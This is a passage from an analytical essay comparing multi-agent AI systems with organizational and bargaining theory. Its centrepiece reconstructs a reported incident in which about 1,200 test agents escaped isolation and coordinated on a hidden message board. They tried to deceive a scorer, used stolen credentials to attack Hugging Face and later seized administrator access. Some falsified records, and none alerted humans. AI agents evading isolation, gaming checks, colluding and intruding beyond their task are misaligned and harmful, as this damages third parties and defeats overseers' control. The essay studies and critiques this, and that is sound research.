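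McEntire says that the single agent "scored 28/28", which suggests that 28 was the number of points available rather than the number of attempts. The other percentages fit this reading. A hierarchy that scored 18 out of 28 would have lost 36 per cent of the points, and a swarm that scored 9 would have lost 68 per cent. If so, the figures measure how much of one job each system completed, not how often such systems fail. McEntire doesn't say in the interview how many times he ran each system.

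McEntire's own accounts also differ. In *Your Agentic AI Is Recreating the Meetings It Was Supposed to Replace*, he describes 28 tasks and writes that the pipeline spent its whole $50 budget on planning. In the interview, he says it spent $1.90 on planning and then stopped making progress. In both accounts, it scored nothing.

The descriptions of the failures are more useful than the percentages. The swarm's agents built services that couldn't connect to each other. The coordinator refused to delegate because it judged dividing the work to be risky. The pipeline's reviewers rejected the code four times and raised 69 objections, none of which identified a verifiable error. (This must have been a different run from the one in the comparison, which never wrote any code.) All nine testing stages reported that zero out of zero tests had passed.

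A stage that approves code without testing it is a clear example of a routine that has outlived its purpose. Private ambition probably doesn't explain it, because the agents shared a model and had no careers to protect. McEntire concludes that organizations fail for structural reasons, whether their members are people or machines. His examples support the routine-based picture, but one software project is too little evidence for a general law.

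McEntire also argues that better models won't solve the problem, because the amount of coordination needed depends on the number of links between agents. If every agent talks to every other, three agents have 3 links and fifteen have 105. By his analysis, coordination would take up about 25 per cent of the work in the smaller group and nearly 70 per cent in the larger one. If all communication went through a coordinator, fifteen agents would need only 14 links.

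His other argument is that information lost at one stage can't be recovered later. It rests on the data processing inequality, a theorem that assumes each stage receives only the previous stage's output. But a scaffold can let every agent read the original instructions, and then the theorem no longer implies that the loss is permanent. Better models might also make fewer mistakes in their summaries.

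### When does a team do better?

A much larger comparison, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), found that teams of agents did better than single agents on some tasks and worse on others. It covered four kinds of team: those led by a coordinator, those whose agents debated as equals, those that combined a coordinator with debate, and those whose agents worked separately. VentureBeat reports that the study tested 180 configurations on four sets of tasks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

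Kahn (2025) reported on the study in *Fortune* before it appeared in a journal. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator did 80 per cent better than a single agent, and a team of agents working separately did 57 per cent better. The coordinator therefore improved the team's result by about 15 per cent (180 against 157, if the single agent scores 100), and the team without one still achieved most of the gain over a single agent. On some other tasks, using a team lowered performance by 39 to 70 per cent.

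None of the three pictures explains both results. A unitary actor could always leave its extra agents idle, so it should never do worse than a single agent. The large losses are evidence against treating a team as one well-informed decision-maker, even when all its members want to finish the task. As the study's title indicates, stronger models may also gain less from working in teams, because a single agent can already do more of the work.

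Some forms of organization seem to help in their own right. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) describes a system from Harvard's Kempner Institute in which 10 to 17 agents bid virtual money for the chance to act. Agents that help complete a task earn money, and those that are repeatedly unhelpful lose it and may have to leave. Bids are meant to show which agent is best suited to the next step, much as market prices carry information that no single buyer has.

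On a set of mathematics problems, a group of agents running on Llama 3.1 improved from 15.9 to 57 per cent accuracy after practice, compared with 51.9 per cent for a single agent using the same model. Performance generally fell when the researchers removed parts of the market, such as the auctions, which suggests that both the rules and the number of agents helped. The researchers have not yet compared the system with a single agent given the same computing budget, so some of its advantage may come from extra computation.

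Economy of Minds supports the internal-bargaining picture, but its designers arranged the competition to serve the group: the agents compete for money that they earn by being useful. The Air Force and CIA had no such arrangement when they argued over the U-2 in the 1960s. As in the simulated countries, the group's behaviour depended on its rules as well as its members. Llama 3.1 is an old model by 2026 standards, and a group of stronger agents might gain less.

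*Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, examines an existing classification of failures in 1,642 records of AI teams at work. It finds that almost all of the failures match problems that any organization has to solve. This supports modeling AI teams as organizations, although such broad categories may fit most failures of any system with several parts.

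Changing how a system is organized provides a stronger test than classifying its failures. The newsletter article *More Robust Multi-Agent Systems* describes researchers who tried to repair two existing systems. AG2, which they used for mathematics, got 84.3 per cent of its answers right. Better prompts raised this to 89 per cent, and a better structure to 88.8 per cent. Either change removed about 30 per cent of the errors. ChatDev, which writes software, improved from 89.6 to 90.3 per cent with better prompts and to 91.5 per cent with a better structure.

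Organization therefore caused some of the errors, but most remained after the repairs. It is often hard to tell what caused an improvement. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) points out that developers often change roles, memory, models and the number of model calls at once. A team may then do better because it has more information or computing time, even if its members coordinate no better than before.

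### Does a group have goals of its own?

A team of agents can produce something quite different from what its members would have made alone. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which single agents and teams were asked to build a news recommendation system, with 50 runs of each. Single agents combined a language model with fixed safeguards in 30 runs, while teams relied on a language model without explicit safeguards in 37.

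In one case, an agent that had written a more balanced algorithm approved a colleague's less balanced proposal without pointing out the difference. This resembles the outcomes that Allison expected governments to produce without anyone choosing them. The safeguards may have disappeared because adding them was nobody's job, so the case doesn't show that the team wanted a less balanced system. That explanation would favour a model based on routines over one in which agents bargained for what they wanted.

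Larger groups can also split. NTT Research's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* describes one run in which 16 agents agreed on the right answer and another in which 64 agents split between two answers. Thomson Reuters traces this work to a workshop paper from NTT Research and Harvard. Two runs can't establish the size at which groups start to split, but they show why an observer shouldn't assume a large group will agree because a small one did.

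Other researchers have looked for patterns that exist only at the level of the group. Suppose two agents each guess 0 or 1 at random, and whether their guesses match determines what happens next. An observer who knows both guesses can predict the next event with certainty, but one guess alone is no help. Information theorists use the term synergy for information that the pair carries but neither member carries alone.

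Riedl (2025), as summarized in Observatory Agent Phenomenology, measured synergy over time in groups of language models playing a guessing game. The agents couldn't communicate and received very little feedback on the group's performance. Groups without special instructions showed strong synergy but little coordination. Agents given their own personas developed stable differences. When also told to think about what the others might do, they began to make complementary choices that served the group's goal.

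The first of these results shows that synergy doesn't imply a common purpose, since it appeared in groups that coordinated poorly. The last result comes closer to showing a unitary actor, but the researchers had supplied both the goal and the instruction to think about the other agents. The groups had a structure that no single agent had, but a goal that no single agent had would be stronger evidence of a unitary actor. Researchers could test for such a goal as Jørgensen and colleagues propose, by changing what the group as a whole could gain.

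## What did the Hugging Face incident show about AI agents acting together?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate and worked together for days. In most experiments described so far, researchers grouped the agents and gave them rules for working together. Nobody did that here, so the agents had to improvise whatever organization they had, although their training may have prepared them for it.

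Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what the agents did. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board in less than a week. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were instances of a single research model that OpenAI used internally and described as highly persistent. The rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

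### Five days in July

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and return a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken into that way, which the test's makers did not intend. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days, so thousands probably faced an impossible task.

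Late on 8 July, one of these agents posted a request for help on what became the main board. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. The next morning, a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget introduced itself to the board's founder. The founder sent its notes to the new agent, which succeeded it and handed out hundreds of assignments.

By then the agents could produce the correct flag for any task, but they believed the flag alone would not earn them a pass. They spent the next two days on projects to deceive the scoring system. These projects led to the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents hoped data stored there would reveal how the scoring worked. On 11 July, hundreds of agents dropped other work to join the attack. Around 1.30 the next morning, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at the same time, and Hugging Face shut out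 the rest on 13 July.

### A mistake they all shared

The agents did all this because of a false belief. They had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that a scorer would read the transcript of each run and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. An agent that had already seen its flag called itself "poisoned" because it expected the scorer to find the evidence. OpenAI was not using such a check, and as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, the agents could have earned a perfect score by submitting the flags they had. Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had expected to find agents stealing answers. Instead, the agents already had the answers and were looking for a way to make them acceptable to the scorer.

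Instances of one model that read the same paper are likely to draw the same conclusion, so agreement among hundreds of them is much weaker evidence than hundreds of separate checks. The agents also influenced each other directly. The founder told its successor in its notes that the scorer was strict, and the successor organized its projects around that claim. The surviving records don't show how many agents formed the belief independently and how many took it from the board.

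Submitting a flag ended an agent's run, so no agent could try one and tell the others whether it had passed. Some tried to get around this by arranging for information about the scoring to reach the board after their runs ended. On 11 July, one volunteer, with help from about half a dozen others, revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer, but this did not show whether the check they feared existed.

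The board also had no outsiders like the civilian experts who corrected the Air Force in 1962. Nearly all the agents on it had the same weights, and the rest came from the same company. An observer who modelled the group as one player with one wrong belief would have predicted its behaviour fairly well.

### Evidence for a single actor

The group also changed direction quickly. About 20 per cent of the agents on the board were working on the attack before one of them confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. Within hours, over 90 per cent were. The second figure is based on the 533 agents that were active at the time and had been on the board for at least four hours, and some of them may have joined the attack only briefly. The 700 attackers were only 58 per cent of the 1,200 agents that ever used the board, but many of the others had presumably stopped running by then or had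 not yet arrived.

Hundreds of people may join a gold rush without forming a single actor. To see whether the agents were doing something similar, the investigators had an AI system classify the reasons that 100 agents gave in their private reasoning when they joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
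| Solutions to its task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting a target program | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

Nearly all of these agents wanted something that could help with their own tasks, and only about a fifth mentioned helping others. Most of the convergence on 11 July can therefore be explained without a common goal, since the agents had the same problem and heard about the same opportunity. However, the investigators had no time to check the classifications. Information about the scorer would also have helped all the agents, so the first row is compatible with either motive.

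Agents that put their own tasks at risk are better evidence. Suppose an agent has a probability s of passing its task, and an experiment would reduce that chance to zero but raise the chances of n other agents by g each. If the agent wants as many tasks as possible to pass, it should volunteer whenever n × g is greater than s. With 300 other agents and a gain of one percentage point each, the experiment would add three passes on average and lose at most one. An agent with the self-referring goal that its own task should pass has no reason to volunteer, though it has nothing to lose by volunteering if s is zero.

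Several of the volunteers thought s was close to zero. One had promised to run an experiment that would probably make its own task impossible, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told the volunteer that it was already poisoned and had no score to lose, while the result could save hundreds. The volunteer gave in, citing fairness. A third agent had a very large budget left and worried about throwing it away, but decided that sacrifice was rational because its prospects were so poor. Either goal could have produced these decisions.

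The agent that invented the experiments on the scorer seems to have had more to lose. As its submission approached, it considered a bolder version, which it estimated would help in less than 5 per cent of cases and might have a risk of more than 20 per cent. It removed the experiment minutes before submitting. In its recorded reasoning, it considered the danger to its own task and gave little weight to what hundreds of other agents might learn, as one would expect from an agent with a self-referring goal.

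Other behaviour is harder to explain that way. Agents regularly shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of agents taking from the board without contributing. Some of this could be reciprocity, and the investigators found a few explicit trades, in which one agent offered to run a process for another if the other would do the same. But an agent whose run is about to end can't be repaid, and several agents, including the founder, still passed on what they knew as their budgets ran down.

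If shared weights explain the cooperation, instances of the minority model should have joined the attack less often. GPT-5.6 Sol produced 122 of the 1,196 transcripts that OpenAI found by searching for use of the board, or about 10 per cent, but Sol agents made up only about 5 per cent of the attackers. These figures imply that roughly 35 of the 122 Sol agents joined (29 per cent), compared with 665 of the 1,074 instances of the internal model (62 per cent). However, the inputs are rounded, and the Sol agents may have had smaller budgets or run at different times. The gap is therefore a reason to compare the two models properly, but it does not establish that shared weights explain the cooperation.

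### Evidence for an organization

The successor sent about 10 per cent of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Its share was closer to 20 per cent on 9 July and fell to about 5 per cent by 11 July, when other coordinators were busier. The agents it gave work to often passed parts of it on. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work that could be traced back to the successor. A sample that small is consistent with a true share of about 17 to 48 per cent, but even the lower figure would be a large share for an agent that had only the authority the others allowed it.

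The successor was not in charge of the attack, though. The founder had asked whether anyone had credentials for Hugging Face, and an agent known as 38148c found some on 10 July. Early the next day, the same agent found the way to read files. A third agent announced the discovery and set up a place on the board for the work, and a fourth became a leading coordinator after a further breakthrough that afternoon. Agents then specialized in "lanes", each covering part of the job. The successor joined because it hoped Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the practice programs. When the agents it had assigned to look found no connection, it seemed to lose interest, although its run ended soon afterwards, which may be why it stopped.

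Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* classifies the group as having several leaders but a single company behind it, and suggests that agents became leaders almost entirely because of the information they found and shared. In Anthropic's research system, by contrast, the scaffold makes one instance the lead agent before work begins. In a government, an official keeps their post even if someone else has better information.

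The agents also developed procedures. They used HOLD to ask others to leave something alone, VETO to block a proposal, and STOP to halt work. A shared file or tool could have an "owner", the only agent allowed to change it. In one case, a file that a team needed disappeared while its owner was unresponsive. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. It looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner thanked it on returning.

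On another occasion, an agent asked the board for consent to email a researcher and request access to a dataset. A second agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first complied. But the procedures worked only when agents left enough time for objections. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when none came.

An agent could also accept another agent's approval in place of its own judgement. Leech and Fraser (2026) argue in *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* that the agents treated the board as an authority, apparently on a par with a developer's instructions. The essayist Rao cites a case from OpenAI's account. In it, an agent recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside its task, but it then saw another agent post a GO and took this as authorization, although neither agent had the power to authorize anything.

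All this resembles Allison's organizational process model, with one large exception. Allison expected an organization to behave tomorrow much as it does today, but most of this group abandoned its projects in a single morning, on 11 July. Its routines were at most three days old, and no budgets or careers depended on them. They also spread unevenly. For example, the first agent to create a personal mailbox on the board never received a message in it, but a second agent apparently had the same idea independently about five hours later, and others were copying it within a day. An opponent who studied the group's routines on Thursday would have known rather little about what it would do on Saturday.

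### How much internal politics was there?

Agents pressured each other, duplicated work and quarrelled over shared resources. The successor complained in its reasoning of "too many duplicate efforts". One agent found that someone had changed a shared file despite its HOLD, concluded that whoever did it was reckless or malicious, and decided to change it back and post a VETO. On 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an unwanted response. Others then began to sign messages cryptographically so that readers could check who had written them. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published the keys needed to check their signatures and sent 429 signed messages, though at least one agent acted on a signature without checking it.

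Most of these disputes were about who was doing what and whether a step was safe, and few were about what the group should achieve. Even the impersonation was a mix-up over names. This is closer to Bendor and Hammond's picture of the ExCom, in which people with a common aim argue about what will work, than to Allison's picture of officials fighting for their departments.

The pressure on volunteers comes closest to a real conflict of interest. The successor often appointed a long-running agent as a recruiter, and the recruiter looked for agents with little budget left to run the dangerous experiments. So agents with time to use the results sent others to take the risks, much as leaders send soldiers to war. But a single planner would have made the same choice, because agents near the end of their runs had the least to lose. We can't tell from the messages whether this was exploitation or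 efficient planning without knowing whether the recruiters would have volunteered in the same position.

The agents disagreed about ethics, but those with doubts never formed an opposing faction. One decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept using stolen credentials but refused to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. Wijk and colleagues found that between three and six agents considered alerting humans, but none tried. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of bounds but continued, reasoning that its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part.

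### What happened when the coordinators stopped

Many agents' runs ended suddenly on 12 July, which was close to an experiment on the group. An AI classifier had picked out eleven agents as the most important coordinators of the attack, and all of them had stopped running by early that morning. The investigators don't know why so many runs ended at once, but they suspect an outside process because the agents had not been discussing a common deadline.

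Work on the Hugging Face attack fell sharply well before the company locked the remaining agents out, but the fall doesn't show how far the group depended on its leaders. Many ordinary agents stopped as well as the coordinators, and the attack had produced little that helped with deceiving the scorer. If the instances had been interchangeable parts of a single actor, others might have been expected to take over the vacant roles, as the successor had taken over from the founder three days earlier. But the founder had time to hand over its notes, and the coordinators on 12 July did not.

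On 13 July, the surviving agents turned back to OpenAI's own systems and obtained administrator credentials for one of them. They also began signing their messages that day, after every major coordinator had gone. A later set of agents rediscovered the board and signed their messages from the start. Evidently, some of the group's organization was stored in messages that newcomers could read, so it didn't depend on any particular member. The board was like a ministry's files in this respect, except that anyone who found it could start work within minutes.

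### Limits of the evidence

OpenAI selected the 1,196 transcripts by searching for agents that had used the board. This sample is suitable for reconstructing the attack but poor for judging how readily AI agents cooperate, because it leaves out every agent that never found the board or never looked for help. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the sample covers at most 6 per cent of them. Many of the sampled agents had found the board while trying to cheat on impossible tasks, so they already differed from agents that were solving their assigned tasks.

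The investigators could read only a fraction of the material themselves because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They delegated most of the analysis to instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These instances made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues warn that this may have made the agents' activity look more impressive and better coordinated than it was. The message counts are less likely to be distorted in this way than the stories about sacrifice and leadership, which analysis agents usually found and summarized.

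About 7 per cent of the transcripts also contained records that agents had deliberately falsified. The investigators noticed only small, obvious tests, but they could have missed more skilful falsifications.

It is also unclear how much the coordination achieved. The agents did things that a lone agent could not, such as passing on information after a run had ended. But during the period investigated, they never found a general way past the scorer, and no scorer of the kind they imagined existed. The investigators found it hard to say how much of the joint effort served the agents' goals and how much was a distraction.

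The largest open question is why the agents cooperated. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had sometimes required them to collaborate, but the investigation did not cover the effects of that training. Patel (2026) likewise writes in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* that in May OpenAI was training a model to work with other agents and to persist when a problem seems impossible. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown has explained that the company now trains some models among other agents, gives them tools for sending messages, and encourages them to reach objectives together. He said that earlier models had learned to think alone and that messages from other agents distracted them.

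The incident can't show whether the agents cooperated because they had the same weights or because they had practiced working in teams during training, since almost all of them had the same weights and the same training. If having the same weights is the cause, instances of any capable model might cooperate this way. If practice is the cause, a company could strengthen or weaken the cooperation by changing the training, and two different models with similar practice might cooperate just as well.

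### A society of agents or a badly secured test?

Leech and Fraser describe the agents as a complex society with a group identity, a dialect and a hierarchy based on merit. Patel goes further, describing three successive "civilizations" at OpenAI, the second of which attacked Hugging Face. The third took over part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* reports that this later attack fell outside the period the investigators could examine, so no outsider has checked how similar its organization was to that of the Hugging Face attack.

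Critics objected first to the language. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, calls the incident more a systems problem than an alignment problem, meaning that OpenAI's setup of its systems was more at fault than the agents' goals. He would have preferred an account written like an air-crash report, and he agrees with the neuroscientist Anil Seth that Patel treats the agents too much like people. Mint's *Thinking of AI agents as digital humans is convenient* makes a similar complaint about comparing agents to humans. Rao also summarizes the security engineer Heidy Khlaaf's argument that an attack can only be judged against the defences it met. OpenAI had put unusually persistent agents with reduced safeguards into a poorly isolated environment and failed to monitor them adequately.

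The security argument explains why the agents could act as a group, since better isolation would have kept them from finding each other. But it doesn't explain what they did once they were in contact. With the same weak isolation, 1,200 agents could also have ignored each other's messages or competed for the same resources.

Rao, whose essay was written with AI assistance, takes a sensible position between the two camps by separating three kinds of autonomy. The agents clearly planned for themselves and, to some degree, organized themselves. Nobody has shown that they adopted a new final goal, since nearly everything they did can be traced to the goal of passing the test. Words such as "veto" and "owner" accurately describe what the agents did with messages and files, whether or not the agents felt anything. "Civilization" implies much more, including lasting institutions, and this group's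 main phase lasted less than a week.

The view that the agents acted as an organization therefore fits the record best, with a shared belief and similar aims providing much of the coordination that a chain of command provides in a government. Cotra concludes, more alarmingly, that the incident was more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She bases this on the agents' motives as well as what they achieved, and their motives are the least certain part of the evidence.

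Researchers could repeat the test under secure conditions and, after a few days of joint work, tell the agents that nobody will read their transcripts. Agents that cared only about passing should submit their flags and stop. If they continued their projects, that would suggest either that the group had acquired aims of its own or that it was following routines that no longer served a purpose. Further runs with different instructions could help distinguish between these explanations.

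## How does internal division change the power to make commitments?

In the attack on Hugging Face, an agent could post a VETO, but it couldn't make hundreds of other agents obey. If Hugging Face had tried to negotiate with the agents, no single agent could have promised that the attack would stop. But internal division can also make a promise or a threat easier to believe, because a side that needs many people's consent to change course will rarely do so.

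Suppose a government has three offices, and each has a one-in-ten chance of wanting to abandon a treaty this year, independently of the others. If all three must agree to abandon it, the probability that the treaty ends is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001. If any one of them can end it alone, the probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.27. The offices disagree equally often in both cases, but the treaty is far safer when all three must agree to end it.

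### Negotiators who cannot concede

Schelling thought a negotiator could gain from lacking the authority to make concessions. In his example, a house buyer binds himself with a bet, but he could instead send an agent. If the agent's board of directors has authorized $16,000 and can't meet again for months, a seller who knows this gains nothing by asking for more. Schelling had spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations before he wrote his essay on the subject, and he recalled seeing such tactics constantly.

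Governments and unions can limit their own freedom to compromise in similar ways. If Congress has fixed the American position by law and won't meet again in time to change it, other governments have to take that position seriously. Schelling also described union leaders who want a wage of $2, expect an offer of $1.60, and stir up their members before the talks. The leaders then can't accept much less than $2 without losing their jobs or control of the union.

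Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988) describes international negotiation as a two-level game, in which a leader bargains with foreign governments at one table and with legislators, departments and interest groups at another. Any deal reached at the first table needs approval at the second, either in a formal vote or because people at home must carry it out. Putnam called the set of deals that would get this approval a side's "win-set". Two governments can agree only if their win-sets overlap, so a small win-set makes failure more likely, but it can also get that side better terms. During the Panama Canal negotiations, the American Secretary of State repeatedly warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty.

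The dispute over a territory worth 100, with a bargaining range of 50 to 70, shows both effects. Suppose that B's general staff must approve any deal and would bear none of the cost of fighting. The staff values a war at 40 instead of 30 and will concede no more than 60, so the range shrinks to between 50 and 60. If the two sides usually settle in the middle, A's share falls from 60 to 55 and B's rises from 40 to 45.

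If the general staff would also gain 12 from a war, perhaps through a larger budget, it would value fighting at 52 and concede no more than 48. A won't accept less than 50, so there is no deal.

The general staff's veto helps B only if A believes in it. Suppose A can make one final demand and thinks the veto is real with probability v. If A demands just under 70, it gets that amount when there is no veto and a war worth 50 to A when there is one, for an average of about 70 − 20v. A demand just under 60 would succeed either way, so the higher demand is better for A whenever v is below 0.5. If A correctly puts v at 0.4, it will demand nearly 70, and war will follow 40 per cent of the time.

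A has good reason to be sceptical, because negotiators often complain about their colleagues at home. A British diplomat quoted by Putnam called such complaints "the natural thing to say at the beginning of a tough negotiation." Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* models players who try to commit before talks begin but may later turn out to be free to compromise. As both players' power to commit approaches zero, the outcome approaches the generalized Nash bargaining solution, which here would divide the gains from agreement according to each side's bargaining strength. With equal strength and no veto, A would get 60, the same as if neither side had tried to commit.

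Division can also widen the choice of deals. Suppose B's parliament can approve either a land swap or a cash payment by majority vote. In this version of an abstract example from Putnam, 45 per cent of members would accept only the swap, 45 per cent would accept only the payment, and 10 per cent would accept both. Either deal would pass with 55 per cent. If 90 per cent would accept only the swap, the payment would fail, so the more united parliament leaves its negotiator fewer options. But whichever deal the divided parliament approves, 45 per cent of its members would have preferred no deal, and some of them may try to undermine it.

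Some evidence suggests that these internal divisions matter in crises. Putnam cites a study by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who at first assumed that governments were unitary actors but found that top decision-makers disagreed in half the crises studied. They concluded that understanding the bargaining inside each government makes it considerably easier to predict the outcome.

### Agreements that are hard to undo

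The political scientist George Tsebelis used "veto player" to mean a person or body that must consent before a government can change existing policy. Adding a veto player never makes change easier, and usually makes it harder if the new player's preferences are far from the others'. A government with many veto players will therefore struggle both to reach agreements and to abandon them.

A veto can solve the commitment problem that Fearon thought could cause preventive war. In the earlier example, B attacked because A couldn't commit to keeping a settlement at 60 once its chance of winning a war had risen to 0.9. Suppose A can't go to war without the consent of its trade ministry, which would lose 35 in a war. The ministry values a war at 90 − 35, or 55, less than the 60 it has under the settlement, so it would veto the war. If B knows this, it can accept the settlement and keep 40 instead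 of fighting for 30. The veto also benefits A, which gets 60 instead of 50.

This works only if the ministry keeps its veto. If A's ruler can replace the minister next year, as Krasner would expect of a strong president, B has little reason to rely on the ministry.

Veto players protect existing policy, which makes a promise to leave something alone easier to keep. A promise to do something new is harder to keep because every veto player has to cooperate. At the Bonn summit of 1978, President Jimmy Carter promised to act on American oil prices, and other governments worried about whether he could get the change through at home. Germany and Japan still carried out their side of the bargain more than six months before he acted, and nearly two years before the new policy took effect. Carter did keep his promise, and Putnam argues that breaking it would have done serious political and diplomatic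 damage, which helps explain why the others were willing to go first.

### Promises that someone else can break

Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government chooses to break a promise, from involuntary defection, in which a leader tries to keep it but can't get others to go along. Congress, for example, refused to approve a change to American customs rules that the government had agreed to in trade talks. Japan's prime minister, Eisaku Sato, failed to keep a promise he had made to President Nixon about textiles.

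Outsiders can find it hard to tell which kind of defection has happened, and a leader who wants to escape a promise may pretend that his colleagues stopped him. An orchestrating AI instance could likewise blame a subagent. B then has to decide whether the orchestrator lied or lacked control, and the answer affects whether a better agreement next time would help.

Some opponents of an agreement, whom political scientists call spoilers, try to destroy it. Using a game-theoretic model, Kydd and Walter (2002) found in *Sabotaging the Peace* that extremist violence is most likely to end a peace process when the side under attack believes the moderates on the other side are strong. If the moderates could have stopped the extremists, an attack suggests that they chose not to. An attack reveals less about the moderates' intentions when they are known to be weak.

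Some invented figures show how large this difference can be. Suppose B initially thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that A's leaders are sincere, and assumes that insincere leaders would let every attack happen. If A's leaders can stop nine attacks in ten when they try, an attack that gets through reduces B's confidence that they are sincere to 0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2), or about 29 per cent. If they can stop only one in ten, the same attack reduces it to about 78 per cent.

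An AI company that advertises its tight control over its agents could therefore face a worse reaction when one of them breaks an agreement. If the company says that a monitor checks every action, others will wonder why the monitor allowed this one. But weak control will lead to more breaches, and B might decide that an agreement isn't worth having even if it still trusts A's intentions.

### A promise made by 1,000 instances

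Suppose A runs 1,000 instances of an AI model and promises B that none of them will enter B's computer network. Each instance has a 0.999 probability of keeping the promise. If the instances decide independently, the probability that all of them keep it is 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 0.37, so the chance of at least one intrusion is about 63 per cent. For B to be 99 per cent confident that there would be none, each instance would have to be about a hundred times more reliable, failing only once in 100,000 cases.

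If the instances' decisions are perfectly correlated, the probability that all 1,000 keep the promise is 0.999, but if one breaks it by entering the network, they all do.

The average number of intrusions is one in both cases, so B's preference depends on how the harm grows with the number of intrusions. If a single intrusion would be a disaster, B is much better off with correlated instances. But suppose B can repair the damage from up to five intrusions, while six or more would destroy the network. The probability of six or more is about 0.0006 with independent instances and 0.001 with correlated ones, so B is slightly safer if they decide independently. If B could survive ten intrusions, the probability of losing the network would fall almost to zero with independent instances but stay at 0.001 with correlated ones.

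Real instances probably fall in between, since a few might misread their instructions while the rest behave well. Suppose half of each instance's 0.001 risk comes from a flaw that would affect every copy at once, and the other half from its own circumstances. The probability that all 1,000 keep the promise is about 0.61, and the chance that they all break it is still one in 2,000. The agents that attacked Hugging Face acted on a false belief that nearly all of them shared, so a shared failure is a realistic worry.

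A monitor can help more than a modest improvement in the instances. If it independently stops 99 out of 100 attempted intrusions, the probability that none succeeds rises from 0.37 to 0.99. But if the monitor runs on the same model as the instances, it might accept their reasons for entering the network, and it would then be most likely to fail when B needed it.

The calculation also assumes that every instance knows about the promise and counts as part of A. With AI systems, neither is certain.

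### Which part of an AI system can bind the rest?

Suppose one of A's instances makes the promise to B on Monday and its task ends that evening. On Tuesday, another instance takes over the talks with an empty context. It has the same weights and might well have made the same promise, but it doesn't know that anyone did. If it enters B's network, its action doesn't fit either of Putnam's categories well, because it hasn't chosen to break a promise and nobody has prevented it from keeping one.

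On Wednesday, the company replaces the model with a newer version. The new instances may read the promise in a file and still interpret it differently. B may have spent months learning how the old model behaved, and much of that knowledge is now out of date. A new government also inherits treaties, but the civil servants who administer them usually stay in their jobs.

The promise may also never have been valid. If a subagent had permission only to collect documents, it couldn't commit A to anything, however sincere it was. B might not have known this, since a message from a subagent can look just like one from the orchestrator.

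One part of the system can bind the rest to a promise only if it controls something the others would need in order to break it, such as access to the network or to money.

| Who makes the promise | How it could bind the others | How the promise could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| A single instance | By persuading them, or by leaving a record that they follow | Its task ends and nobody reads the record |
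| The orchestrator | By deciding which tasks and tools subagents get | Another orchestrator takes over, or a subagent finds another route |
| The operator of the scaffold | By programming it to block actions that break the promise | Someone changes the software, or an instance gets around it |
| The company | By controlling the models, software and money | The company decides that breaking the promise is worthwhile |

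A single instance has the least power to make commitments, although its promise may still be useful as evidence of how its copies would behave. The company can bind the most, but it can also undo any restriction it has imposed, so B needs to know what the company would lose by doing so.

A shared record solves the simplest problem, which is that later instances don't know what earlier ones promised. The founder of the Hugging Face message board showed that this can work by passing its notes to a successor, but the successor also inherited the founder's mistaken belief about the scorer. Later instances must find the record, recognize it as genuine and act on it. If each step succeeds 95 per cent of the time, all three succeed about 86 per cent of the time. Giving B a copy would at least stop A from quietly losing the record.

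If A has a single authorized signatory, and B knows that only messages signed with that signatory's cryptographic key can commit A, B can ignore a subagent that improvises a demand for 69. As with the agent with fixed instructions in Schelling's example, A could also publicly limit its signatory to settlements above a certain figure. B would then know that pressing the signatory to go lower was pointless.

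However, an AI system might be able to give its signatory new instructions in seconds. Schelling's agent is convincing because the board can't meet for months. A's limit would need a similar delay, such as a rule that no change takes effect until the talks are over. Even then, the limit would apply only to what A agrees to, and a subagent could still break into a network without a signature.

### The Algorithmic Corporation

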